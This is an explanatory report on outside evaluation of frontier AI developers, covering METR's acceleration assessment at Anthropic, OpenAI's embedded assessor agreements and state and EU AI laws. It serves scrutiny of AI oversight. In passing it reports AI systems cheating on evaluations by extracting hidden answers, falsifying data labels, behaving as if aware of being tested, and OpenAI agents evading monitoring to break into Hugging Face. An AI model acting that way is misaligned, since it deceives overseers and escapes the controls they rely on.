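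Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic would prefer money from a common pool or from governments, but that neither source exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so it earns money from Anthropic as an evaluator and depends on Anthropic as a supplier. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions for embedded evaluators would probably rule this out. The arrangement also resembles the old system in Gujarat, under which factories paid their own auditors. Accenture has other clients and a reputation to protect, but so did some of those audit firms.

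Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that a good evaluation depends on evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, EconoTimes reported. Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's models broke into in July, is in early talks to become one of Anthropic's evaluators.

### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data

When Anthropic announced the October terms, METR had already been studying the company's research for two months. Anthropic's staff use Claude to write most of their code and to help run experiments. If each model speeds up work on the next one, dangerous abilities could arrive faster than the company can build protections against them or outsiders can test for them. METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, how much of the speedup was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to stop the speedup from growing.

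METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined staffing figures, surveys, data about training, such as the computing power used for each kind, and benchmark scores for unreleased models. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reported that METR got more access than it had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. The evaluators did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic did not offer them.

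The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

METR gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When it included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores might have understated what its models could do, which would exaggerate the later increase, or Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

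METR had information that an evaluator who waited for launches would have lacked, and it made a real difference to the result. Mowshowitz (2026) observed in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that there had been a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change. The unreleased models make that explanation harder to believe. METR also learned when each model became available to most employees, so it could place unreleased models on the same timeline as the rest.

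Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. This estimate covers only tasks that someone can state clearly and grade, like those in a benchmark, while researchers also have to decide which experiments are worth running.

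METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, with other causes mattering more in late 2025. The evidence for this split is weaker. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried many more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls on Slack, staff estimated on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR was right to give the polls very little weight, since people who set up experiments faster may still have to wait a week for a training run.

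METR also saw no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the published version.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) told investors that the company did not yet believe its work was moving twice as fast.

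METR had also read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to Brinsa. METR worked through the private figures and found that one important indicator pointed to a speed-up of 1.97 times. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

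Anthropic's public statement was not false. The company's best guess was below two, and the statement described the summer, whereas METR's main conclusion concerned October. But the statement gave the impression that Anthropic was comfortably below two, when its staff knew that "almost at two" was closer to the truth. Readers had good reason to care about the difference, because the company's policy treats a doubling of the pace of progress as a threshold.

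METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the assessment, agreed that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but called it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, went further after reading her colleagues' review. Mowshowitz quotes her as writing that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed.

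METR's headline figure is not enough to determine whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. If AI is responsible for 80% of a doubling, a simple calculation suggests that AI alone has made Anthropic about 1.8 times as fast, which is slightly below the threshold. Anthropic's policy also compares current progress with the years from 2018 to 2024, while METR compared it with a later period. Honest people could easily disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, which is a good reason not to leave the decision entirely to the company.

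### What Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a notice about redactions. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR writes that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some of the redactions were difficult to describe without revealing what they covered.

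This power is broader than the limited exceptions reported in October. The assessment began two months before Anthropic announced those terms, so METR may have done it under an older agreement. It is unclear whether the next assessment will be less heavily redacted.

Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, conceded that the cuts made it harder for others to check METR's work, but said the missing details had commercial value and might help rivals speed up. Brinsa identifies McCandlish as the Responsible Scaling Officer, so McCandlish seems to have returned to the post he handed over to Jared Kaplan in 2024. If so, he is one of the two people who decide on launches.

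His argument deserves to be taken seriously even by people who distrust Anthropic, because anyone worried that AI companies are speeding each other up should not want one of them to publish instructions. METR itself had two security incidents earlier in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive in either incident, but an evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is an obvious target.

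Anthropic alone decided what to remove, even though it had a strong commercial interest in withholding the same facts that are dangerous to publish. In 2025 METR said publicly that Anthropic's redactions were reasonable. This time it recorded the company's explanation without endorsing it, and warned that readers would have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Cotra anticipated this problem in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). In her own view, not METR's, it was too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" because the science of these risks was so young. Nobody has settled how to measure whether AI is speeding up research or whether a model would resist human control, so other researchers need to see the evidence and debate it.

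More people could see the evidence without all of it being made public. Mowshowitz would have accepted the redactions in exchange for the assessment, but he thought Congress should want to see the full version and endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion to subpoena Anthropic. Evaluators from another organisation could also examine the same evidence under the same confidentiality rules. If they independently reached a similar conclusion, readers would not have to rely on a single team.

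### Is METR independent enough?

A month and a half before the assessment came out, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) gave several arguments that METR was not.

The most serious concern was about personal ties. METR had disclosed that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works in a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.

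METR's funding is also less separate from AI companies than it looks. AI companies sell tokens, so a large free supply is worth a lot even if METR uses it only for research. Coefficient Giving, a major funder of work on AI risk, once funded the organisation from which METR split off. Coefficient Giving's own main funders have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works there and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. METR has mostly cut its tie to Coefficient Giving, as Gyges accepted, but it received $10 million through a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspected that everyone involved had expected the money to reach METR, but admitted having no proof.

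METR is also much smaller than Anthropic, with about 35 employees to Anthropic's thousands. Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, whereas a bank cannot send its examiners away. Gyges thought Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors was so misleading that it could be used to prevent real regulation.

METR is a poor match for a bank examiner, since it has none of an examiner's legal powers and probably has more friends at the company. But it still provided some check on Anthropic. It told the public that a risk report failed to support its own conclusion. It also revealed that Anthropic's private estimate was closer to two than the company had indicated, and it put the redactions at the top of the page. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so the evidence seems to have changed their minds.

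None of this hurt Anthropic very much, though. Amodei had been arguing since September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and that the industry should therefore slow down. METR's finding supported him. Investors also learned from it, in the month when Anthropic first sold shares to the public, that the company's research was speeding up. Gyges' worry about friendship and access applies to findings that Anthropic would hate, such as evidence that its staff had hidden an incident or that a model due out next week was unsafe. METR has not yet published a finding like that about Anthropic, either because it has found none or because it has not been in a position to look.

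Two and a half people were enough for METR to analyse a set of benchmark scores well, but too few to also watch how thousands of employees use unreleased models, which Amodei proposed as part of embedded evaluators' work. The $71 million will help METR hire, if it can find enough qualified people who do not already have friends at Anthropic.

### The seven questions

1. Who employs and pays the evaluators? METR does, from grants and donations, with free tokens from Anthropic. Accenture's evaluators work for a firm that Anthropic pays.

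2. Who can dismiss them? Only METR can fire its staff. Anthropic can stop letting them in, which for an embedded evaluator has much the same effect.

3. Who chooses the questions and the time allowed? METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions, and it had eleven weeks, compared with ten business days for Claude Mythos 5.1.

4. What may they see? They may see a great deal, including figures on unreleased models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, noted that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or to those models.

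5. Who receives the findings unedited? Anthropic does, since it has to read them to decide what to remove. Whether the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust received the full assessment is unclear. The Trust could have requested its own outside review of the August risk report but had not done so when Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, commented on it.

6. Who controls publication? METR decides whether to publish and what to conclude. Anthropic decides how much of the evidence readers get.

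7. Can a finding delay or stop a launch? METR has no power to stop one. Its assessment concerned the speed of research, not a particular release, and when Amodei announced a pause in new releases at the end of November, the reason he gave was weak misuse classifiers, which METR had not been asked to examine. An embedded evaluator who found a serious fault in a model before launch could warn Anthropic's staff at once, and could later tell the public that the company had gone ahead anyway. That threat may be worth something, provided that Anthropic does not redact the fault.

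## OpenAI's outside assessors and the dispute over their terms

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Two months later, the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and by early December Apollo was publicly complaining that OpenAI had shrunk Apollo's assignment. Still, OpenAI promises outsiders much more in these agreements than its earlier testers usually got.

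### What outside testers could do before

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside groups test its models before release. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sets out the terms. Testers signed nondisclosure agreements and by default worked on models ready for release or close to it. OpenAI offered to pay all of them, though some declined, and never made payment depend on the results. It reviewed and approved what they published, checking for confidential material and factual errors.

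The contract excerpts that OpenAI attached were stricter than this summary suggests. They treated the agreement's terms and anything a tester produced with an unreleased model as confidential. A tester who found a serious fault before a launch would need written permission to publish it.

Outside assessors also often had little time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that limited access, information and time can make outside tests less rigorous. Apollo had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra, and could read the model's reasoning on only two of them. According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41–51% of samples, Astra mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded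 that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

### METR's note on GPT-5.6 Sol

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI gave METR the final version, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual guardrails), the model's raw reasoning, and answers to a safety questionnaire.

METR usually estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was very difficult to estimate because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours counting cheating as failure and more than 270 hours counting it as success, and METR considered neither figure robust. It relied partly on other benchmark scores,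 which OpenAI supplied, to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

METR disclosed at the start of its post that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve it. In a footnote, METR said that it had not changed any conclusion or softened its tone, and that it had an informal understanding that the team would look only for confidential material. However, OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

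Nothing suggests that OpenAI abused this power. But engineers and lawyers can identify a trade secret without help from the communications department, whose job includes protecting the company's image.

METR was also somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught its models misbehaving and shared the incidents, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. But it added that future models might get better at evading the monitors, and that nobody could rule this out without deep access to OpenAI's internal systems. Within weeks, OpenAI's agents evaded the company's monitoring and broke into Hugging Face. METR's reading of what it had been shown was reasonable, but it could not inspect the monitors itself.

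### From Altman's promise to the November agreements

Altman made his promise after details of the break-in came out and after Anthropic said it would bring in embedded evaluators. Dario Amodei wanted the evaluators to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026).

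The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November are more modest than Altman's pledge. OpenAI gives assessors access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, noticed that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under an accord with the White House and did not mention the pledge. He welcomed the choice of assessors but thought OpenAI appeared to be retreating from the pledge.

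| | What it will assess | Access | Length | Who it writes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff | Four months | The public, in two reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; probably also its monitors | Samples of checkpoints, the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records from that run | Unclear | Unclear |
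| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents | Six weeks from early December | The public and the Safety and Security Committee |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | The model's internal workings | Unclear | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

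METR will look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. OpenAI selects the training run, but METR can set its own priorities within it. The two have only a preliminary agreement for METR to assess the monitors, which it tried to defeat in an earlier exercise.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine the quality of OpenAI's tests. This could be useful because OpenAI's own tests missed that a 2025 update made its model flatter users. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce can request more access during the pilot and will report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce also plans a fuller assessment, with broader access, in early 2027.

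Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model. The main readers of its findings will be OpenAI researchers who can use them to fix problems, so the arrangement looked to Mowshowitz a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a sign of independence, but the possibility of another offer gives Goodfire a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

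### Apollo's terms

Apollo will study what it calls subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the methods that keep it, or its successors, aligned and under control. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) argued that a developer can safely continue building frontier models only if it can confidently make four claims. OpenAI agreed that Apollo would test nearly identical ones:

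1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

The other claims depend heavily on the fourth. If a model can plan subversion without leaving any trace in its reasoning, good test results and a clean record inside the company are much weaker evidence.

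Someone who sees only the finished model will struggle to check the claim about training. In earlier work with OpenAI, Apollo found that as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly put the grader's preferences ahead of what users ask for. To tell whether this happened in a particular model, evaluators need checkpoints from several stages of training and records of what OpenAI rewarded.

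Six people from Apollo are to work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will write one report on training incentives and another on the remaining claims, and each will include the questions they could not assess.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the cuts affect its conclusions, and it has described this right to explain the limits of its work as essential. The older contracts, which made their own terms confidential, included no similar right. METR had a similar right at Anthropic, but readers of its November assessment still did not see most of the best evidence.

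Apollo's evaluators may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported OpenAI's reply that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it, which the agreement calls an attestation, or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an approved engineer mentions that one of the monitors failed for a weekend. Apollo can look for the logs, but if they lie outside the agreed scope, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal publicly and explain how it weakens Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot repeat what the engineer said. The request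 would also alert OpenAI that somebody had talked, and if few contacts are approved, it may be easy to guess who.

There is a reasonable case for this rule. Remarks over lunch are often wrong, and OpenAI should have a chance to correct an error before it appears in a report. The list of contacts could also make some employees more willing to talk. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, their colleagues could not be sure which outside contacts it allowed, but anyone on the list knows they may speak to Apollo. The list does not help an employee who has seen something alarming and is not on it. That person would probably be the least willing to tell OpenAI before speaking.

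### "One part of one model's training"

Critics objected to the agreements as soon as OpenAI announced them. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She also pointed out that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. Formal documents record what a team decided, but Slack messages may show who disagreed and which problems nobody had time to fix. Mowshowitz reported that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

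Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, answered that the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Starting small is sensible when nobody has much experience of letting outsiders into a company with such valuable secrets. But Altman did not make his promise conditional on standards, and any employee can read Slack, so the lack of standards is a poor excuse for giving less than he promised.

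The disagreement sharpened in early December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). He added that OpenAI was disappointed by an attempt to influence its decisions while the two sides were still talking. Nightingale wrote in a memo that the access was too limited to assess Apollo's four claims.

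Chen's word "initial" may mean that OpenAI wanted to start with a small piece of training and add more later. But the company's announcement had promised Apollo access in the first stage to "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints", as well as monitoring systems and the behaviour they had flagged. Access to one part of one model's training could let Apollo judge part of the first claim, but it would reveal almost nothing about how models behave when OpenAI's staff use them. OpenAI's published description of the agreement favours Apollo, though the full agreement is not public and OpenAI's case may be stronger than it appears.

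Apollo called the project a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations, and had said earlier that the terms fell short of its standards for a credible one, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). It had also negotiated the right to talk about such limits. Chen's response suggests that using this right has a drawback, because Apollo has to ask the people it has just criticised for more access.

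### Who controls what evaluators publish

In October, Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, only weeks after endorsing the evaluators' editorial freedom. The companies feared that evaluators would share their secrets with rivals. The precautions under discussion included having employees observe the evaluators at work and preventing anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

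Both precautions would protect secrets, but they would also make the evaluations worse. An engineer is less likely to admit a mistake to an evaluator when a colleague is watching. Restricting evaluators to one company also makes it harder to compare how developers handle the same problem. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the companies do not seem to have barred whole organisations from working with competitors, though they could still bar individual evaluators.

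A person familiar with earlier dealings with the companies told Reuters that information the companies consider valuable often overlaps with what evaluators need to judge a risk. For instance, the way OpenAI rewards a model during training is probably a trade secret, but it is also the main evidence for Apollo's first claim, so no contract can fully protect it and also let readers check the claim.

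Apollo Research proposed in its September principles that evaluators should try to verify or falsify specific safety claims and report the results publicly. Readers could then see which claims the evaluator confirmed, rejected or left unsettled, even when a company removes a lot of evidence. But the method may miss dangers that nobody has made a claim about.

More access does not guarantee a useful answer, because evaluators also need time and better methods. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that the results of outside evaluations are useful. METR, for example, had the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and its raw reasoning, but its estimate of the model's time horizon still varied more than twentyfold depending on how it treated cheating.

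### How the terms compare with the Forum's minimum conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum published its five minimum conditions on 18 September, two months before OpenAI announced its agreements. The signatories included Jacob Steinhardt, chief executive of Transluce, and Charles Foster, who works on policy at METR. Both signed in a personal capacity. OpenAI's terms meet some of the conditions.

1. **Independence.** Besides its limits on payment and other business with the company, the Forum wants evaluators to keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace, and it controls its own report apart from redactions. METR accepts no money from AI companies for evaluations. Goodfire is the most doubtful case, since it provides a service to OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI's rules also cover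 conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

2. **Different viewpoints.** OpenAI chose several organisations with different methods, as the Forum recommends. But the Forum also wants them to cover a range of important risks, and all four are working on alignment, safeguards or monitoring. None has an assignment to assess cyberattacks, although OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for them in September, or biological weapons.

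3. **Transparency.** Apollo and Transluce can both describe the terms of their work and explain how redactions affected it. Transluce will also send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee and can raise concerns with it directly. This comes close to the unfiltered communication with boards that the Forum asks for. But OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property "and other non-public information", which is much broader than the Forum's list of permitted redactions. The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so it fails this part of the condition outright.

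4. **Protection from retaliation.** The Forum's concerns here are lawsuits and lost funding. Transluce and METR do not rely on payment from OpenAI for their evaluations, which gives them some protection. It is unclear whether any of the agreements limits OpenAI's right to sue. OpenAI can still decline to invite any of them back.

5. **Access.** OpenAI does not meet the Forum's standard, which is the access that its own senior risk assessors have. Transluce says so plainly, and Apollo's evaluators need permission to talk to most of the staff.

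The evaluators presumably accepted less than this minimum because they had little bargaining power and thought some access was better than none. That was probably the right choice for a short pilot, provided they publish the gaps and the next agreement closes them. If the terms stay the same, OpenAI will be able to say that respected outsiders work inside the company, even though it still decides most of what they see.

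### The seven questions

| | Outside testers before November 2026 | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs and pays them? | Their own organisations; OpenAI offered payment | Apollo; OpenAI's contribution is unclear | Transluce; no payment from OpenAI |
| Who can dismiss them? | Their employers, though OpenAI could stop inviting them | Apollo, though OpenAI controls access | Transluce, though OpenAI approves the staff and controls access |
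| Who chooses the questions and the time? | Testers chose their methods; OpenAI often allowed little time | Apollo devised the four claims, but the two sides dispute the scope | The two agreed a scope and six weeks |
| What may they see? | Usually a model close to release, sometimes with its reasoning | Selected internal models and records; the extent is in dispute | A handful of models and selected tests |
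| Who receives the findings unedited? | OpenAI | OpenAI; the board's access is unclear | OpenAI and the Safety and Security Committee |
| Who controls publication? | OpenAI had to approve it | Apollo, subject to redactions | Transluce, subject to redactions and the ban on internal models |
| Can a finding delay or stop a launch? | Only by persuading OpenAI | Only by persuading OpenAI | Only by persuading OpenAI or the committee |

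### Can an assessor affect a launch?

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, the day after it announced the agreements and before Transluce was due to start, so the embedded assessments could not have had much influence on that launch. Nothing OpenAI or the assessors have announced allows an assessor to stop a later launch or requires OpenAI to wait for the assessors' reports.

The assessors could still affect a launch indirectly. Goodfire may have the best chance of changing a model because it reports directly to the people training it, who can fix a fault without outsiders knowing. METR could warn OpenAI about misbehaviour in its largest training run before the resulting model reaches customers. Apollo's main influence comes from its public reports, but a four-month assessment may finish after OpenAI has released the models it covers.

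Transluce has the most direct route to a body that can stop a launch, because it will give the Safety and Security Committee a full report that management has not edited. If the tests OpenAI relies on turn out to be weak, the committee's directors will have grounds to demand better ones before the next launch. They may also learn about faults in an internal model that Transluce cannot mention in public, but only if the report reaches them before OpenAI releases the model.

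## Laws, government testing and the power to stop a release

The evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic cannot stop a launch, and both companies can withdraw the evaluators' access. A law could change that, but few of the laws in force by December 2026 are designed to. California's law mainly requires companies to describe how they make decisions, and the European Union's also sets requirements for staffing and outside tests. The US government nevertheless held back models from both companies in June 2026, without a law written for that purpose.

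### Publishing how launch decisions are made

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it tests for catastrophic risk, uses third parties, and reviews the results when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. When it releases a new model, it must also summarise its risk assessments and outside evaluators' role in them. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

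SB 53 lets a company write its own framework and makes the promises in it enforceable. The framework could let the chief executive decide alone and still comply. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, when SB 53 was not yet in force. The law would have let it explain the change three weeks after the launch. Google's 22-day delay in publishing a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro would be much harder to defend now that SB 53 is in force.

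California's governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 that would have required outside audits and prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The case for starting with disclosure is that nobody yet knows which safety measures work best, so a legislature could easily require the wrong ones. But disclosure only helps if somebody acts on the information.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law. The legislature's original version would also have banned releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law does not. New York gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually gives them 15 days. Both states' definitions of an incident include some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, according to the Future of Privacy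 Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

### Assigning responsibility inside the company

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the large-scale risks they pose. The EU's code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show that it complies with the Act by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

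Companies that follow the safety chapter must decide who oversees risk at board level, who manages it, who monitors it, and who assures the board that the arrangement works. The last role resembles the internal auditor that Jonas Schuett recommended. Companies must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, so Jan Leike's complaint that his team at OpenAI struggled to get computing power would now be relevant to a regulator.

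The code does not specify who should make the launch decision. A company may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable, but it sets the criteria itself. The company must explain its reasoning in a report to the Commission's AI Office, though the public may get only a summary.

### Requiring outside evaluators

SB 53 requires a company to describe its use of outside evaluators, while the EU code generally requires it to use qualified evaluators who are independent of the company. A company can do without them if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the code's process, or if it looked for qualified evaluators early and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

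Both exceptions are sensible, since companies release many small updates and there are few qualified evaluators. But the company is the first to judge whether an update is as safe as its predecessor, and OpenAI misjudged an update that made GPT-4o too flattering.

A bill in the Massachusetts Senate would instead require large developers to hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. A fixed schedule would keep launch dates from cutting assessments short, and evaluators could follow changes in a company between releases. But two releases could fall between assessments if they were as close together as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in early September, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November. Developers would also hire their own evaluators, as factories in Gujarat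 did before the experiment there.

The third approach is a promise from the companies. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk for xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to introduce internal controls, work with an "independent external auditor" who would assess whether the controls worked, and set up a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports.

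The accord is not legally binding. Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In early December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to aim for a first meeting of the board committees by 31 January. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

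Companies vary in how well they keep such promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, used companies' disclosures to score them on eight pledges they had made in 2023. Scores differed widely, with OpenAI highest at 83%. Two weeks before the accord, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations argued in a letter to the Senate that voluntary transparency reaches only as far as companies allow. They wanted mandatory, independent audits.

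The board committees may be the most useful part of the accord, because an auditor who reports to directors does not depend entirely on management to pass on bad news. The auditor checks the controls, but the accord gives neither the auditor nor the government a say in whether a particular model is released.

### Protecting staff who speak up

SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe there is a substantial danger to the public, a company may not punish them for reporting it to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also offer an anonymous way to report such dangers internally and keep their directors informed about the reports.

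The EU's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It can protect someone who goes to the press, but normally only if the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent.

These laws would help an engineer who reported a hidden incident to a regulator, but they would probably help little in a case like Tomek Korbak's, whose dispute with OpenAI was partly about talking to METR. Neither California nor the EU has a rule for AI quite like the one that lets Boeing's representatives talk freely to the aviation regulator.

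### What the British and American institutes test

UK AISI, which the British government set up in 2023, tests models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking and helping with biological or chemical weapons, and checks how well their safeguards hold. It has also found AI agents taking actions that nobody asked for. Companies give it access to their models voluntarily, and no British law lets it demand access or delay a release.

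Its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also works through voluntary agreements. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI evaluate their models before release. It had run 40 evaluations by then, some with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to SenX AI (2026), a daily news digest.

A government tester doesn't need a company's fees and can see classified intelligence about how an attacker might use a model. But if the company chooses whether to give access, the tester has the same reason as a private evaluator to stay on good terms with it. The tester also answers to politicians, who may have their own views about who should get which models.

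### How Washington held back two companies' models

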